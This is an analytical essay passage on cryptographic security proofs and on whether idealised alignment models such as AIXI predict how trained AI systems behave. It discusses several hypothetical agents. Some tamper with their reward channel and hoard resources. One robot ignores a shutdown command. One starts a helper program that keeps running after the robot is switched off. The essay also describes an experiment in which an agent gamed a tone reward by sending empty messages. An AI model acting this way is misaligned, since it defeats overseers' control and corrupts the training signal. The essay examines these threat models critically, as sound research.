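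### The dispute over security proofs

Cryptographers were arguing about the value of their proofs long before most of these failures were discovered. Koblitz and Menezes (2007), in *Another look at "provable security"*, complained that the theorem-proof style of pure mathematics was often of limited relevance to cryptography and led to confusing papers. The article appeared online in 2006. Oded Goldreich, who helped invent the trusted-party definitions of security, replied that year in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006), calling its claims "utterly wrong".

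Koblitz and Menezes agree that writing a proof makes designers more precise, rules out some kinds of attack, and can expose a weakness when the proof won't go through. But they object to the word "proof" because outsiders may take it to mean complete certainty and see no point in examining the scheme further. They prefer the word "argument". They also want designers to keep sensible precautions that a proof doesn't require. Hugo Krawczyk, for instance, removed a check from a key-agreement protocol because his proof seemed not to need it. Some versions of the new protocol were then open to an attack that the check was meant to prevent.

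Goldreich thinks that rigorous analysis matters more in cryptography than anywhere else. An adversary acts after the designer has finished and will probably do something the designer didn't expect, so the designer's intuition about likely attacks is of little use. It is safer to assume only that the adversary's computing power is limited, and to prove that no strategy within that limit succeeds. When a proved scheme fails, he usually blames the definition of security. In his view, mistakes in proofs are a reason to be more careful, as they are elsewhere in science.

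SSH fits Goldreich's account well. The 2002 definition left out something the receiver did, and researchers fixed this with a better definition and a new proof. Relying on intuition would not obviously have worked better, since experts generally considered SSH's design sound before the attack.

Goldreich's account works less well for Kyber. Kyber's definition of security arguably should have included timing, but the timing depended on the settings used to compile the program. He limits his essay mainly to research and says that applying it takes judgement and a deep understanding of the theory. This is reasonable, but much of the danger lies in the application. Koblitz and Menezes treat interpreting a theorem as a further stage of the argument, which should tell practitioners exactly what the guarantee covers. The shuffled training programs also failed at this stage, because their developers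 reported a correct theorem about a procedure they hadn't run.

OCB2 raises problems for both sides of the debate. Goldreich's advice to be more careful does little to explain how a mistake in an international standard survived for so long. But the attack came from close mathematical study of the scheme, so it gives little support for relying on intuition. Koblitz and Menezes seem right that people cannot treat proofs as essential and then dismiss errors in them as unimportant.

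The two sides swap their usual positions on random oracles. Goldreich would abolish the random oracle model because, although he considers it a useful sanity check, too many people mistake it for evidence of real security. Koblitz and Menezes defend it, arguing that decades of searching for failures had produced only contrived ones. They add that schemes designed to avoid random oracles can be more complicated and more vulnerable in practice. One such signature scheme lets a stranger claim someone else's signature as his own. The simpler scheme it was meant to improve on prevents this if all users share a fixed exponent.

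The 2025 attack strengthens Goldreich's position. He had warned that a counterexample that looks contrived in one setting may be natural in another. Earlier counterexamples used specially designed protocols, but Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov attacked a standard one. They still needed a specially designed program, and their result does not break every scheme whose proof uses a random oracle. It seems best to treat these proofs as evidence about particular uses of a hash function. A proof system that lets an adversary choose the program deserves more suspicion than a simple signature scheme.

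Gaps between proofs and practice can also turn out to be harmless. HMAC is a widely used method for authenticating messages and deriving keys. Backendal and Haller (2024), in *Thriving in Between Theory and Practice*, explain that its original proofs covered only secret keys of one fixed length, supplied through one of its two inputs. TLS and other protocols used keys of varying length and sometimes put the secret in the other input. Analyses of at least five protocols assumed that this was safe. That remained a conjecture until 2023, when Backendal and others proved it for the ways people use HMAC in practice.

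Neither side has the numbers to settle the broader question. Goldreich states that schemes based on intuition have failed far more often than those with clear definitions and rigorous analysis. This is plausible, but he gives no count. Koblitz and Menezes list many failures without saying how many proved schemes survived. We can learn from a collection of failures where security arguments break, but not how often they do or whether the same designers would have done better without proofs.

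Cryptographers learned a great deal from attacks on finished systems, and for alignment this is the most troubling part of the record. Researchers could measure a device's timing, run OpenSSH in a laboratory and publish a forged OCB2 message, and maintainers could then fix the software or withdraw the standard. A theorem about a very capable AI system might have similar gaps, but the people relying on it might not get a chance to repair them after the first serious failure. They would have to look for channels missing from the model, errors in the proof and differences between the proved and implemented algorithms while the system was still weak enough to test safely.

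## The argument that idealised models mislead

Most of the cryptographic failures happened because a reasonable model left out a detail, but some critics of alignment theory think its models describe the wrong kind of system. On this view, even a correct theorem leads people to expect behaviour that real AI has no particular reason to show. Different critics say that AIXI solves a problem developers never posed, that results about unlimited intelligence may be false everywhere short of the limit, that words such as "reward" and "goal" presuppose the conclusion, and that the theorems' conclusions depend mostly on their assumptions. Any of these objections could be right even if the others are wrong.

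### Reward as a goal and reward as a signal

Much of the dispute concerns an argument that Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne published in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). To set aside the difficulty of judging how well the world is going, they assume a magic box that displays the right answer as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

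The agent must learn from experience what its reward depends on. Everything it has observed fits two hypotheses, that its reward is the number on the box or that its reward is the number the camera reads. The developers want it to believe the first, but their data cannot support the first over the second, because the two numbers have always matched.

A capable learner has a reason to find out which explanation of its reward is right. It can test this by holding a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If its reward rises to 1, its best plan is to keep the paper there and stop anyone from removing it. Using more resources can always make the paper slightly safer, so the agent always has a reason to acquire more. The University of Oxford summarised the conclusion as being that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

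Cohen later defended the argument's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about an unknown environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It has no large bias against the hypothesis that its reward depends on the physical apparatus.
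4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with enough options can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to try the experiment, and the last two let it take control of the apparatus despite human opposition. Cohen thinks the second, third and fourth are the most likely to fail. For example, he allows up to a 30% chance that the fourth will fail for at least 30% of the very advanced agents that incautious people run. But he allows only a 10% chance that every such agent will violate at least one assumption. He calls all these figures deliberately optimistic.

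The third assumption clearly fails in some settings. Cohen's example is an agent that has only seen chessboards. "Reward comes from winning" is a much shorter hypothesis than one that describes the Earth, a computer on it, and the memory cell that records who won. If the longer hypothesis took 20 more bits, AIXI would give it about a millionth of the shorter one's weight. More games would never change that ratio, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. An experiment that sacrifices one unit of reward would then be worth trying only if success would bring more than about a million units. Cohen replies that agents doing useful work need a model of the real world anyway, and will often start from a pretrained one, so adding the computer and its memory cell takes few extra bits.

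Wyeth, Hutter and Aram Ebtekar are the core team of AIXI Labs, a small non-profit in London. They plan to study risks and safety measures using variants of AIXI, then test the best ideas on agents built from language models. A commenter on *Announcing AIXI Labs*, published in July 2026, accepted that theorists can define a series of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to think that AI systems trained by popular methods form such a series.

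AIXI only has to collect reward, whereas developers use reward to signal the behaviour they want. These two problems coincide in a computer game if the agent is too weak to cheat, but they differ in more complex settings. The commenter is not surprised that Cohen's agents then ignore what the signal was meant to convey, because the problem they solve does not require it to convey anything. In practice, developers have settled on pretraining followed by short episodes with a fairly secure reward channel. The commenter thinks this method has lasted partly because it communicates what developers want, and that any move to longer tasks is plausible only if the method still communicates this.

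The commenter would rather study an assistance game, in which an agent tries to do what a person wants while unsure what that is. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne also consider this case and expect the agent to interfere with the person's signals. The commenter objects that they combine a learner of unlimited ability with the crudest possible signal. People know that everything they learn about one another's wishes reaches them through their eyes and ears, yet they still learn those wishes. The commenter might be persuaded by a series of agents, each better at the assistance game than the last, that ends in one as insensitive to the signal as AIXI.

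Replying to comments under the announcement, the lab addressed a different worry, that its work could help someone build a dangerous agent. It said it would not advocate training language models to be more like AIXI and would, if anything, advise against it. This suggests that any convergence towards AIXI depends on how developers choose to train their systems, which was part of the commenter's point.

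Wyeth also has a fallback position, which the announcement calls the "modest stance". He provisionally holds that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence. This view can hold even if real systems do not turn into AIXI, because the model only has to include the difficulties that textbook models leave out, such as traps and agents that corrupt the process meant to teach them.

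The commenter's objection has some force even against the modest stance. AIXI's formula contains a reward but no teacher whose intentions the reward expresses, so it is easier to describe the teaching failing with it than succeeding. Wyeth comes close to conceding this in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* (2026), where he asks whether the reinforcement learning framework misses the alignment problem entirely by assuming perfect alignment to the process that yields reward. He doesn't think existing assistance games do better, because their designers must specify in advance who the person being assisted is and exactly how she departs from perfect rationality.

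His main argument in that essay depends less on AIXI. A person's preferences are complicated, so an agent probably has to become competent before it can learn them, or even learn to care about them. But a competent agent can already interfere with its own training. The commenter's account of developers has a related gap, because developers must notice that a training method has stopped conveying what they want before they can abandon it, and Cohen's agent would have every reason to look well behaved until it controlled the apparatus. The objection therefore undermines using AIXI to predict where current training leads, but doesn't show that current training will keep working.

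### The limit and the way there

Suppose an agent can tamper with its reward channel, losing 50 units of reward once and then gaining an extra 0.1 at every remaining step. With *n* steps left, the net gain from tampering is 0.1*n* − 50, which is positive only if more than 500 steps remain. An agent with 10,000 steps left gains 950. A theorist could prove that every sufficiently far-sighted reward-maximiser in this world tampers.

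An agent that maximises reward only within a 100-step episode can gain at most 10 from tampering, so it leaves the channel alone, however intelligent it is. Running a million such episodes makes no difference. Discounting later rewards can have the same effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in the DQN experiments, an endless stream of 0.1 per step has a present value of only 10. The factor would have to exceed 0.998 for tampering to increase the agent's total discounted reward.

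Intelligence matters if it lowers the cost of tampering. If a cleverer agent finds a way to tamper at a cost of 5, the threshold falls to 50 steps, and the 100-step agent will tamper too. Cohen makes this point about his fourth assumption. Tampering has a high cost only if no low-cost method exists anywhere in a vast space of plans, which is hard to be sure of. The cost can also matter for trained agents. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents relieved a simulated need directly instead of doing their tasks, until a modest cost on the shortcut restored the intended behaviour.

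Cohen agrees that a short horizon casts serious doubt on the assumption. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed a variant of AIXI with such a horizon, which maximises reward only within the current episode. The agent spends the episode sealed in a box with its human operator, and opening the box ends the episode, so nothing the agent does to the outside world can increase that reward. Cohen doubts that many developers would accept this arrangement unless they shared his worry, since many people will want agents that plan for the long term.

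An idealised model that describes a limit can also mislead, because a system can come to resemble the limit without all its properties approaching those of the limit. In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), the philosopher John Norton imagines stretching a sphere of radius 1 into an ever longer ellipsoid. It looks more and more like an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio of surface area to volume is 2, but its own ratio falls from 3 towards 3π/4, or about 2.36. If you stretch the sphere into a capsule instead, a cylinder with rounded ends, the ratio does approach 2. The same infinite cylinder is therefore a good guide to this ratio for long capsules but a poor one for long ellipsoids.

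Increasingly capable AI systems might similarly approach AIXI in, for example, the reward they earn on ordinary tasks, but never in how they treat the reward channel. Ruling this out would require knowing something about how these systems become more capable. *Modeling versus Implementation* acknowledges that models like AIXI leave out the initial conditions from which intelligence grows. The lab lists related questions as open, including how limits on computation affect the preference for simple hypotheses.

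Wyeth seems to accept the practical consequence. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), he writes that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, "at best". He therefore hopes to transfer only guarantees that survive changes by a constant factor. He thinks such changes would probably spoil an attempt to give a machine exactly the right values, so he puts more hope in systems that cause little damage while they keep asking for clarification.

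However, the gap between current systems and the limit could narrow. Wyeth expects companies to run systems on tasks that last for weeks, with many reward-based updates during them. In the tampering example, that could take an agent past 500 steps without anyone intending to change its incentives.

### What the words assume

Alex Turner, who proved some of the early theorems about power-seeking, objects to the word "reward" itself. His slogan is that "reward is not the optimization target", and one can see what he means from a simple training rule. A network with weights *θ* takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward *r*. The training program then changes the weights:

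$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the network takes that action in that situation, and the gradient ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more likely. The step size *α* and the reward *r* determine how far the weights move. A positive reward makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The reward multiplies the update, and the network need not receive it as an input. Turner suggests calling the reward a "cognition-updater" instead.

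It is not obvious that a network trained with reward will want the reward. Suppose developers press a button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to bin the trash, such as its ability to recognise trash. The robot may later realise that it could press the button itself, and that this would make it more inclined to press buttons. If it cares about clearing trash, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot obsessed with buttons would clear less trash.

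The word "reward" does no harm in theorems about AIXI, which remain true if one replaces it with "quantity *r*", but it causes confusion when people apply those theorems to trained networks. People call both kinds of system "reinforcement learning agents", so readers can easily mistake a theorem about a planner like AIXI for a theorem about anything that reward-based training has produced.

Cohen thinks the disagreement is substantive, because some tasks require an agent to seek reward deliberately. He imagines an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. To do well, it must use the score to work out what counts as success, then pursue that. Cohen argues that an agent that has learned this strategy will consider it in other settings and find that it works there too. His opponents reply that people bring prior ideas of success to a new game and adjust them.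 Cohen sees no real difference, because if reward measures success, pursuing the causes of success amounts to pursuing reward.

This shows that a very capable agent must be able to pursue a score, but not quite that it would choose the score over what the score was meant to measure. For example, a person can play a game for points without wanting to hack the scoreboard.

Turner also points out that most people don't seek to stimulate their brains' reward circuits at any cost. Cohen replies that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because many of their drives, such as sexual attraction, are innate. Cohen seems right that humans are weak evidence about a system shaped only by reward, but language models first learn to predict text, so they aren't such systems either. A pretrained model already has a concept of reward, so training could reinforce reasoning about reward from the beginning.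 Turner has since acknowledged that this weakens one of his arguments. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that standard training won't spontaneously produce systems that reliably prefer reward to completing the task.

Wyeth expects that a network trained on long and varied tasks, if it generalises well, will probably generalise as a reward-seeker. If its aim changed abruptly at the start of a new year, one might expect its abilities to break down in the same way. But in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, he says his argument doesn't require the network to become a reward-seeker. He sees little cause for relief if a system learns to pursue something stranger than reward and performs just as well.

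The word "goal" is also ambiguous. Wyeth points out that AIXI, with a bad enough prior, could keep believing something wildly false about where its reward comes from. Its goal would still be reward by definition, but it would behave much like a trained system that had learned the wrong goal.

Theorists often assume that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical signal, called a reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify exactly what this requires of a goal. One standard requirement excludes absolute priorities, such as refusing to accept even the smallest extra chance of disaster in exchange for any amount of usefulness. A theorist who treats every goal as a reward to maximise therefore excludes a kind of goal that a safety engineer might want.

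Rewording a problem can also remove one danger and leave another. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt and colleagues worry that an agent will rewrite the program that computes its reward. One hypothetical agent is meant to learn whether to gather rocks or diamonds, but finds that it gets more reward by altering the program and avoiding correction. Cohen calls this a phantom problem for an agent that plans using a model of the world, because an agent that already knows its reward function need not model the function as something its actions could change. But he argues that the agent would still tamper with the observations that the function takes as input. Cohen prefers to drop the phrase "reward function" and ask how people can set up a physical process that delivers rewards. The danger he describes remains under that wording, so it does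 not come from the phrase.

### Conclusions that come from the assumptions

Power-seeking theorems are meant to show that agents with very different goals will tend to seek power, because power is useful for most goals. In a toy version, an agent at a fork can go left to a single final state or right to a junction that leads to any of three other final states. If each of the four states is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, it goes right with probability 75%. With 99 states on the right, the probability is 99%.

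The calculation is correct, but the result comes from treating all the final states alike. Suppose the state on the left is "finish the job and stop", and training makes it the agent's favourite 90% of the time. The agent then goes right only 10% of the time, no matter how many states are on that side.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading power-seeking theorems face five challenges. In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs a strong version of the claim that many different goals lead agents to seek power, and that none of the leading defences establishes this version. His demand seems fair, because it is much easier to show that having more options helps with most goals than to show that a trained system will pursue options until it disempowers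 humanity. Turner conceded a smaller point about his own early results in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, where he called one relationship he had proved "a bit tautological" because both sides of the equation implicitly depended on the same variable. He still thought there was a good chance that a fully general theorem existed.

In *Realism about rationality* (2018), Richard Ngo questions whether intelligence has a simple and powerful mathematical theory. He suspects that rationality is more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Physicists can define momentum exactly, whereas fitness, though a useful concept, depends on countless details of an organism's body and surroundings. If he is right, giving an agent a tidy utility function may change what kind of thing it is.

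Biologists have useful mathematics about fitness, which makes the comparison with it less discouraging than it sounds. In a large population that reproduces by cloning, a gene that gives its carriers 1% more offspring will spread from 1% of the population to half in about 460 generations. The model doesn't explain why the gene helps, but biologists can measure the 1% advantage. Alignment theorists often lack an equivalent measurement, such as how much a given network values keeping its options open.

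The off-switch game shows how assumptions can decide a result. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced it in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) as a simple form of assistance game. A robot can carry out a proposed action, switch itself off, or defer to a person who either allows the action or switches the robot off. If the person always knows what she wants and chooses accordingly, the robot never does worse by deferring, and its uncertainty about her wishes gives it a reason to do so.

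Now suppose she makes the wrong choice 5% of the time. The robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.99 and −20 with probability 0.01. Acting at once is worth

$$0.99\times10-0.01\times20=9.7$$

If the robot defers, the person allows a good action 95% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time, so deferring is worth

$$0.99\times0.95\times10-0.01\times0.05\times20=9.395$$

A robot that is 99% sure its action is good acts without asking, because it expects to lose more from the person's mistakes than from its own. If it is only 60% sure, acting is worth −2 and deferring is worth 5.3, so it defers. With these payoffs, the robot defers only when it thinks the action has between about a 9.5% and a 97.4% chance of being good. Below that range, it switches itself off. The robot that is 99% sure would defer only if the person erred less than about 2% of the time.

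All this assumes that the robot's probabilities are reasonable. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal version of the assistance game. It shows why the assumption matters by constructing cases in which programmers' errors in describing the possible rewards remove a system's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

The same thing can happen with a mistaken prior in the numerical example. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is 0.6, but the programmers enter 0.99. The robot acts without asking and loses 2 on average, when deferring would have gained 5.3. Even if it does ask and the person tries to switch it off, it still calculates an 84% chance that the action is good and she has made a mistake. It therefore values continuing at about +5.2 and will ignore the command if it can. Carey recommends designing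 systems that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works, even if other parts of the prior are wrong.

The game also limits the robot to three moves. Cohen points out that an advanced agent could start a helper program before anyone became suspicious, and the helper would keep running after the person switched the original off. The robot could then defer to the person, as recommended in the model, without giving them any real control.

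### When an idealisation is harmless

The usual reply to all these objections is that every model idealises. Wyeth gives this reply and adds that what matters is whether and when the resulting model is useful. Every model does idealise, but that includes bad models, so this fact alone can't justify a particular model. Philosophers of science have tried to say more about when simplifying is legitimate.

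Michael Weisberg distinguishes three practices in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007). In Galilean idealisation, scientists distort a system to make it easier to analyse and intend to remove the distortion later. AIXI's unlimited computation is easiest to defend this way. In minimalist idealisation, scientists keep only the factors that make the most difference. Wyeth's modest stance is minimalist, so it needs evidence that AIXI keeps the right factors. In the third, scientists use several incompatible models of the same thing for different purposes, as Wyeth does when he switches between AIXI and reflective oracles. That is reasonable as long as they have grounds for choosing a model other than wanting a particular answer.

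A Galilean idealisation can be tested by putting the omitted factor back and checking whether the result still holds. Without air resistance, a steel ball five centimetres across would take 2.02 seconds to fall 20 metres, and including air resistance adds less than a hundredth of a second. For a feather, the same simplification would be wrong by many seconds. A physicist can work out both errors in advance because the theory of falling objects can include air resistance.

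Some results about idealised agents pass this test under certain conditions. When a cost and a horizon are put back into the tampering problem, the conclusion still holds for agents with more than 500 steps left. With human error put back into the off-switch game, the robot still defers when it is unsure but no longer does when it is confident. Anyone relying on that result would have to find out whether their robot was unsure or confident.

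Theorists have also begun to model the agent as part of its world. Wyeth and Hutter studied a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions along with its perceptions, instead of treating the actions as coming from outside the world it models. They tried to state precisely the failures that people attribute to AIXI as an embedded agent, and to prove that these failures occur. When such a proof succeeds, it shows within the theory itself that separating the agent from its world was not a harmless simplification.

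The test matters less when people don't use a model to make predictions. In *Scrying, Modeling, and Nerdsnipe* (2026), Wyeth uses "scrying" to mean studying one thing closely while hoping to get ideas about another. He counts MIRI's work on self-referential logic as an example. An unrealistic model can be a good source of ideas, which people can then check in other ways. But Wyeth admits that nobody has a theory of when scrying works, and warns that researchers can become so absorbed in the mathematics that they forget what they wanted to learn about. He guesses that this happens less to people who use models to predict, because failed predictions correct them.

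Turner's objection concerns how training gives a large network its aims, which is the hardest missing factor to add to a formal model. Theorists can add a horizon, a cost or a fallible person to a formula, but nobody can yet write down this process. The claim that trained systems will seek reward as AIXI does is therefore a hypothesis, and testing it requires experiments on those systems.

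## What trained systems show about idealised predictions

An experimental result favours an idealised model only if rival explanations made that result less likely. Suppose the idealised model gives a result a 90% chance and a more ordinary explanation gives it 80%. The result then multiplies the odds in favour of the idealised model by only 1.125. If the ordinary explanation had given it a 10% chance, the result would multiply the odds by nine. Researchers have tested at least four idealised predictions on trained networks, and most of the results are closer to the first case than the second.

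### Universal prediction

The first prediction is that networks come to approximate Solomonoff induction, the predictive part of AIXI, as they grow and train on more varied data.

Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tested this by training networks on the output of random programs. They wrote a programming language with seven instructions, ran each program for up to 1,000 steps, and had the networks predict each symbol of the output from the ones before it. A network that reached the minimum average error on unlimited data of this kind would have to match a version of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length and running time. This is true almost by definition, because the best predictor for any source of data is the one that reproduces its probabilities. The experiment therefore tests whether ordinary training comes close to that minimum.

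Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for the output of random programs, so the researchers also used a simpler source for which the best possible predictor is known. The largest transformer, a small network of the kind used in today's language models, matched that predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On the program data, larger networks did better than smaller ones. Transformers trained only on program output also became slightly more accurate on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

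On sequences of 1,024 symbols, however, the transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older type of network, did better. The theory covers only the first 256 symbols, so this failure doesn't contradict it. But a predictor that had learned the rule behind a sequence should be able to keep applying it. The results fit at least as well with the more ordinary explanation that networks learn to predict the kind of data they are trained on.

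Later work has asked how much an imperfect match matters. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that a predictor's total squared error in a particular environment is at most about

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w}+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

where *w* is the environment's share of the training distribution and *η* is how far the predictor's average loss exceeds the ideal, in bits per sequence. The second term is the cost of approximation, and it can be enormous for rare environments.

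To see why, suppose an opening occurs in one sequence in a million, and coin flips replace the predictor's next 10,000 guesses after it. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss to those rare sequences, so the average loss per sequence rises by at most 0.01 bits. But in an environment that always begins with this opening, the predictor's total squared error could be about 5,000, compared with about 14 for the ideal predictor. Averaged over environments in the proportions used for training, the extra error is only of the order of *η*.

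The theorem shows that a good average score permits such gaps, not that trained networks have them. It still limits what developers can conclude from the score. Even if a language model were very close to Solomonoff induction on average, it could behave nothing like it in a rare situation, and safety arguments are often about rare situations.

The broader claim that powerful agents converge towards AIXI is still too vague to test. In a reply under *Announcing AIXI Labs*, the lab calls language models the best known approximation of AIXI, but it names no measurement that could show this to be false. Wyeth does admit that his earlier model of what language models could not do has, on the whole, not made correct predictions.

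### Staying close to an imitation

Developers often train a language model to imitate human text, then train it further with reward while penalising it for behaving too differently from the model that only imitates. They hope the penalty will stop it from doing things that no person would do.

The usual penalty is the KL divergence, which measures, on a logarithmic scale in nats, how much more likely the new policy makes its own actions than the imitation does. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitation gives pressing it a probability of one in 1,000. The imitation is nearly perfect, with an error of about 0.001 nats. Yet an agent that always presses the button incurs a penalty of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. The penalty can therefore keep the agent close to the imitation while still letting it do things people never do.

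Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that even an ideal imitator has this weakness. For every program that predicts a person's behaviour, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts whatever maximises reward. Both programs fit all the data from before the event equally well. If the longer program needs 30 extra bits, the imitator gives it about a billionth of the shorter one's weight. An agent can therefore wait for the event and switch to maximising reward for a total penalty of about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it then runs. Collecting more human data helps extremely slowly, because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

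The experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as the imitation. An agent played a teacher chatting with a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the agent earned reward when another program judged the student's replies positive in tone. The agent had a fixed penalty budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages as the teacher. These tended to produce empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used much of its budget to establish the silence and little to continue it. With 10 nats it did the same less reliably. Another language model compared transcripts and judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

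A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that the imitation would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen et al. doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a student who is talking. This is a plausible guess, but they did not count how often it happens.

They also made the conversations longer without raising the total budget. Empty messages were about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. If the agent's behaviour depended on the average penalty per word, it should have become more human-like, so the result supports the theory's emphasis on a one-off penalty for switching.

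The rest of the evidence does less to distinguish the theorem's explanation from others. Under the theorem, reward-maximising behaviour incurs little penalty because a short program can describe it, but silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify this part of the argument. The agent also did not wait for an unprecedented event, which is the theorem's most alarming feature. A simpler possible explanation for the silence is that language models tend to continue repetitive patterns, and an agent trained on a crude reward found a pattern that earned it. An experimenter could separate the explanations by offering the agent two patterns that are equally rewarding and equally rare in the training text, one simple and one complicated, and testing whether the penalty discourages the complicated one more.

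### Coherent preferences

If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent its preferences. Theorists usually assume that capable agents have no such cycles. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked in *Utility Engineering* whether language models have fewer such cycles as they become more capable.

They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and required each model to pick one. They then fitted a score *s* and a variance *v* to each outcome, so that the probability of choosing outcome A over outcome B was

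$$\Pr(A\text{ over }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s_A-s_B}{\sqrt{v_A+v_B}}\right)$$

Here Φ turns the difference in scores into a probability, which is one half when the scores are equal. The scores predicted choices better for more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas coin-flip choices would do so in 25%.

The low number of cycles in models' preferences clearly rules out random choice, but few people would have expected a capable model to choose randomly. A more serious alternative explanation is that models have absorbed from their training text a rough sense of how good things sound. Anything that ranks outcomes by a single impression will have few cycles, whether or not it has goals.

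Some critics question the use of forced choices. According to *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that the same model valued lives in different countries equally once it could give a neutral answer. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends" when asking for their stated preferences, and they chose one of these between 48% and 100% of the time. These results show that the format of the question affects how definite a model's preferences look. The neutral answers don't prove indifference, however, since developers may have trained the models to be tactful.

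Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, devised a harder test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and had models compare every version with the same 30 alternatives. A model should choose a better version over a given alternative at least as often as it chooses a worse one. On average, the models' choices put all seven versions in the correct order only 59.5% of the time, although the models ordered 97% of pairs correctly when they compared the versions directly.

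The choices mostly moved in the right direction, even though a score of about 60% looks low. Each sequence has six steps, so if the steps were independent, getting each one right 92% of the time would produce that score. The results across model sizes are stronger evidence against the prediction. Without step-by-step reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41%. With it, they scored 58%, 74% and 59%. Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model was not the most coherent. However, three models are a small sample, and developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, which makes size a poor measure of what a model has learned.

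Another explanation is that one model contains several coherent rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models about moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In one dilemma about a runaway car, a model tended to save a male executive over a male athlete and an old woman over the executive, but the athlete over the old woman. A mixture of rankings often predicted such choices better than a single noisy ranking.

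Their statistical test assumes all outcomes are equally noisy, whereas Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary, so the test doesn't directly refute the earlier model. But a genuine cycle like the one above conflicts with both models, because both give each outcome a single score. It is less clear that the separate rankings represent separate values. Several of the systems tested also seemed to need more than one ranking for city populations, which have a single correct order, so some of the rankings may be different ways of guessing.

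Coherence also seems to depend on what the choices are about. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found almost no cycles in models' choices between investment portfolios, but the models broke another standard axiom, that adding an irrelevant option should not affect the choice between the others. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. A single ranking of moral principles fitted 36 of the 60 sets of answers, and no model gave transitive answers in all 12 of its sets.

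All these studies ask models what they prefer. Mazeika and colleagues came closer to studying action by asking open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time. But an agent that maximises utility should also work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this on seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted scores to the models' choices, and these scores predicted 94% of new choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Language-model judges compared pairs of entries without knowing what had been promised.

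| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. The last suggests that the models did not simply ignore the promised outcome, although training against helping with harmful projects could also explain that result. The models might also have doubted that the sponsor existed. Even so, the two accounts predict different results on this test, and the result favours the view that learning to rank outcomes has not given models goals.

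The original prediction is compatible with nearly all of this evidence because it doesn't specify how coherent a capable model should be, or in which choices. Its defenders can say that today's models are not yet capable enough. To make the prediction testable, they would have to state in advance how coherent a model should be at a given level of capability, and in which actions that coherence should appear.

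### Pursuing the reward

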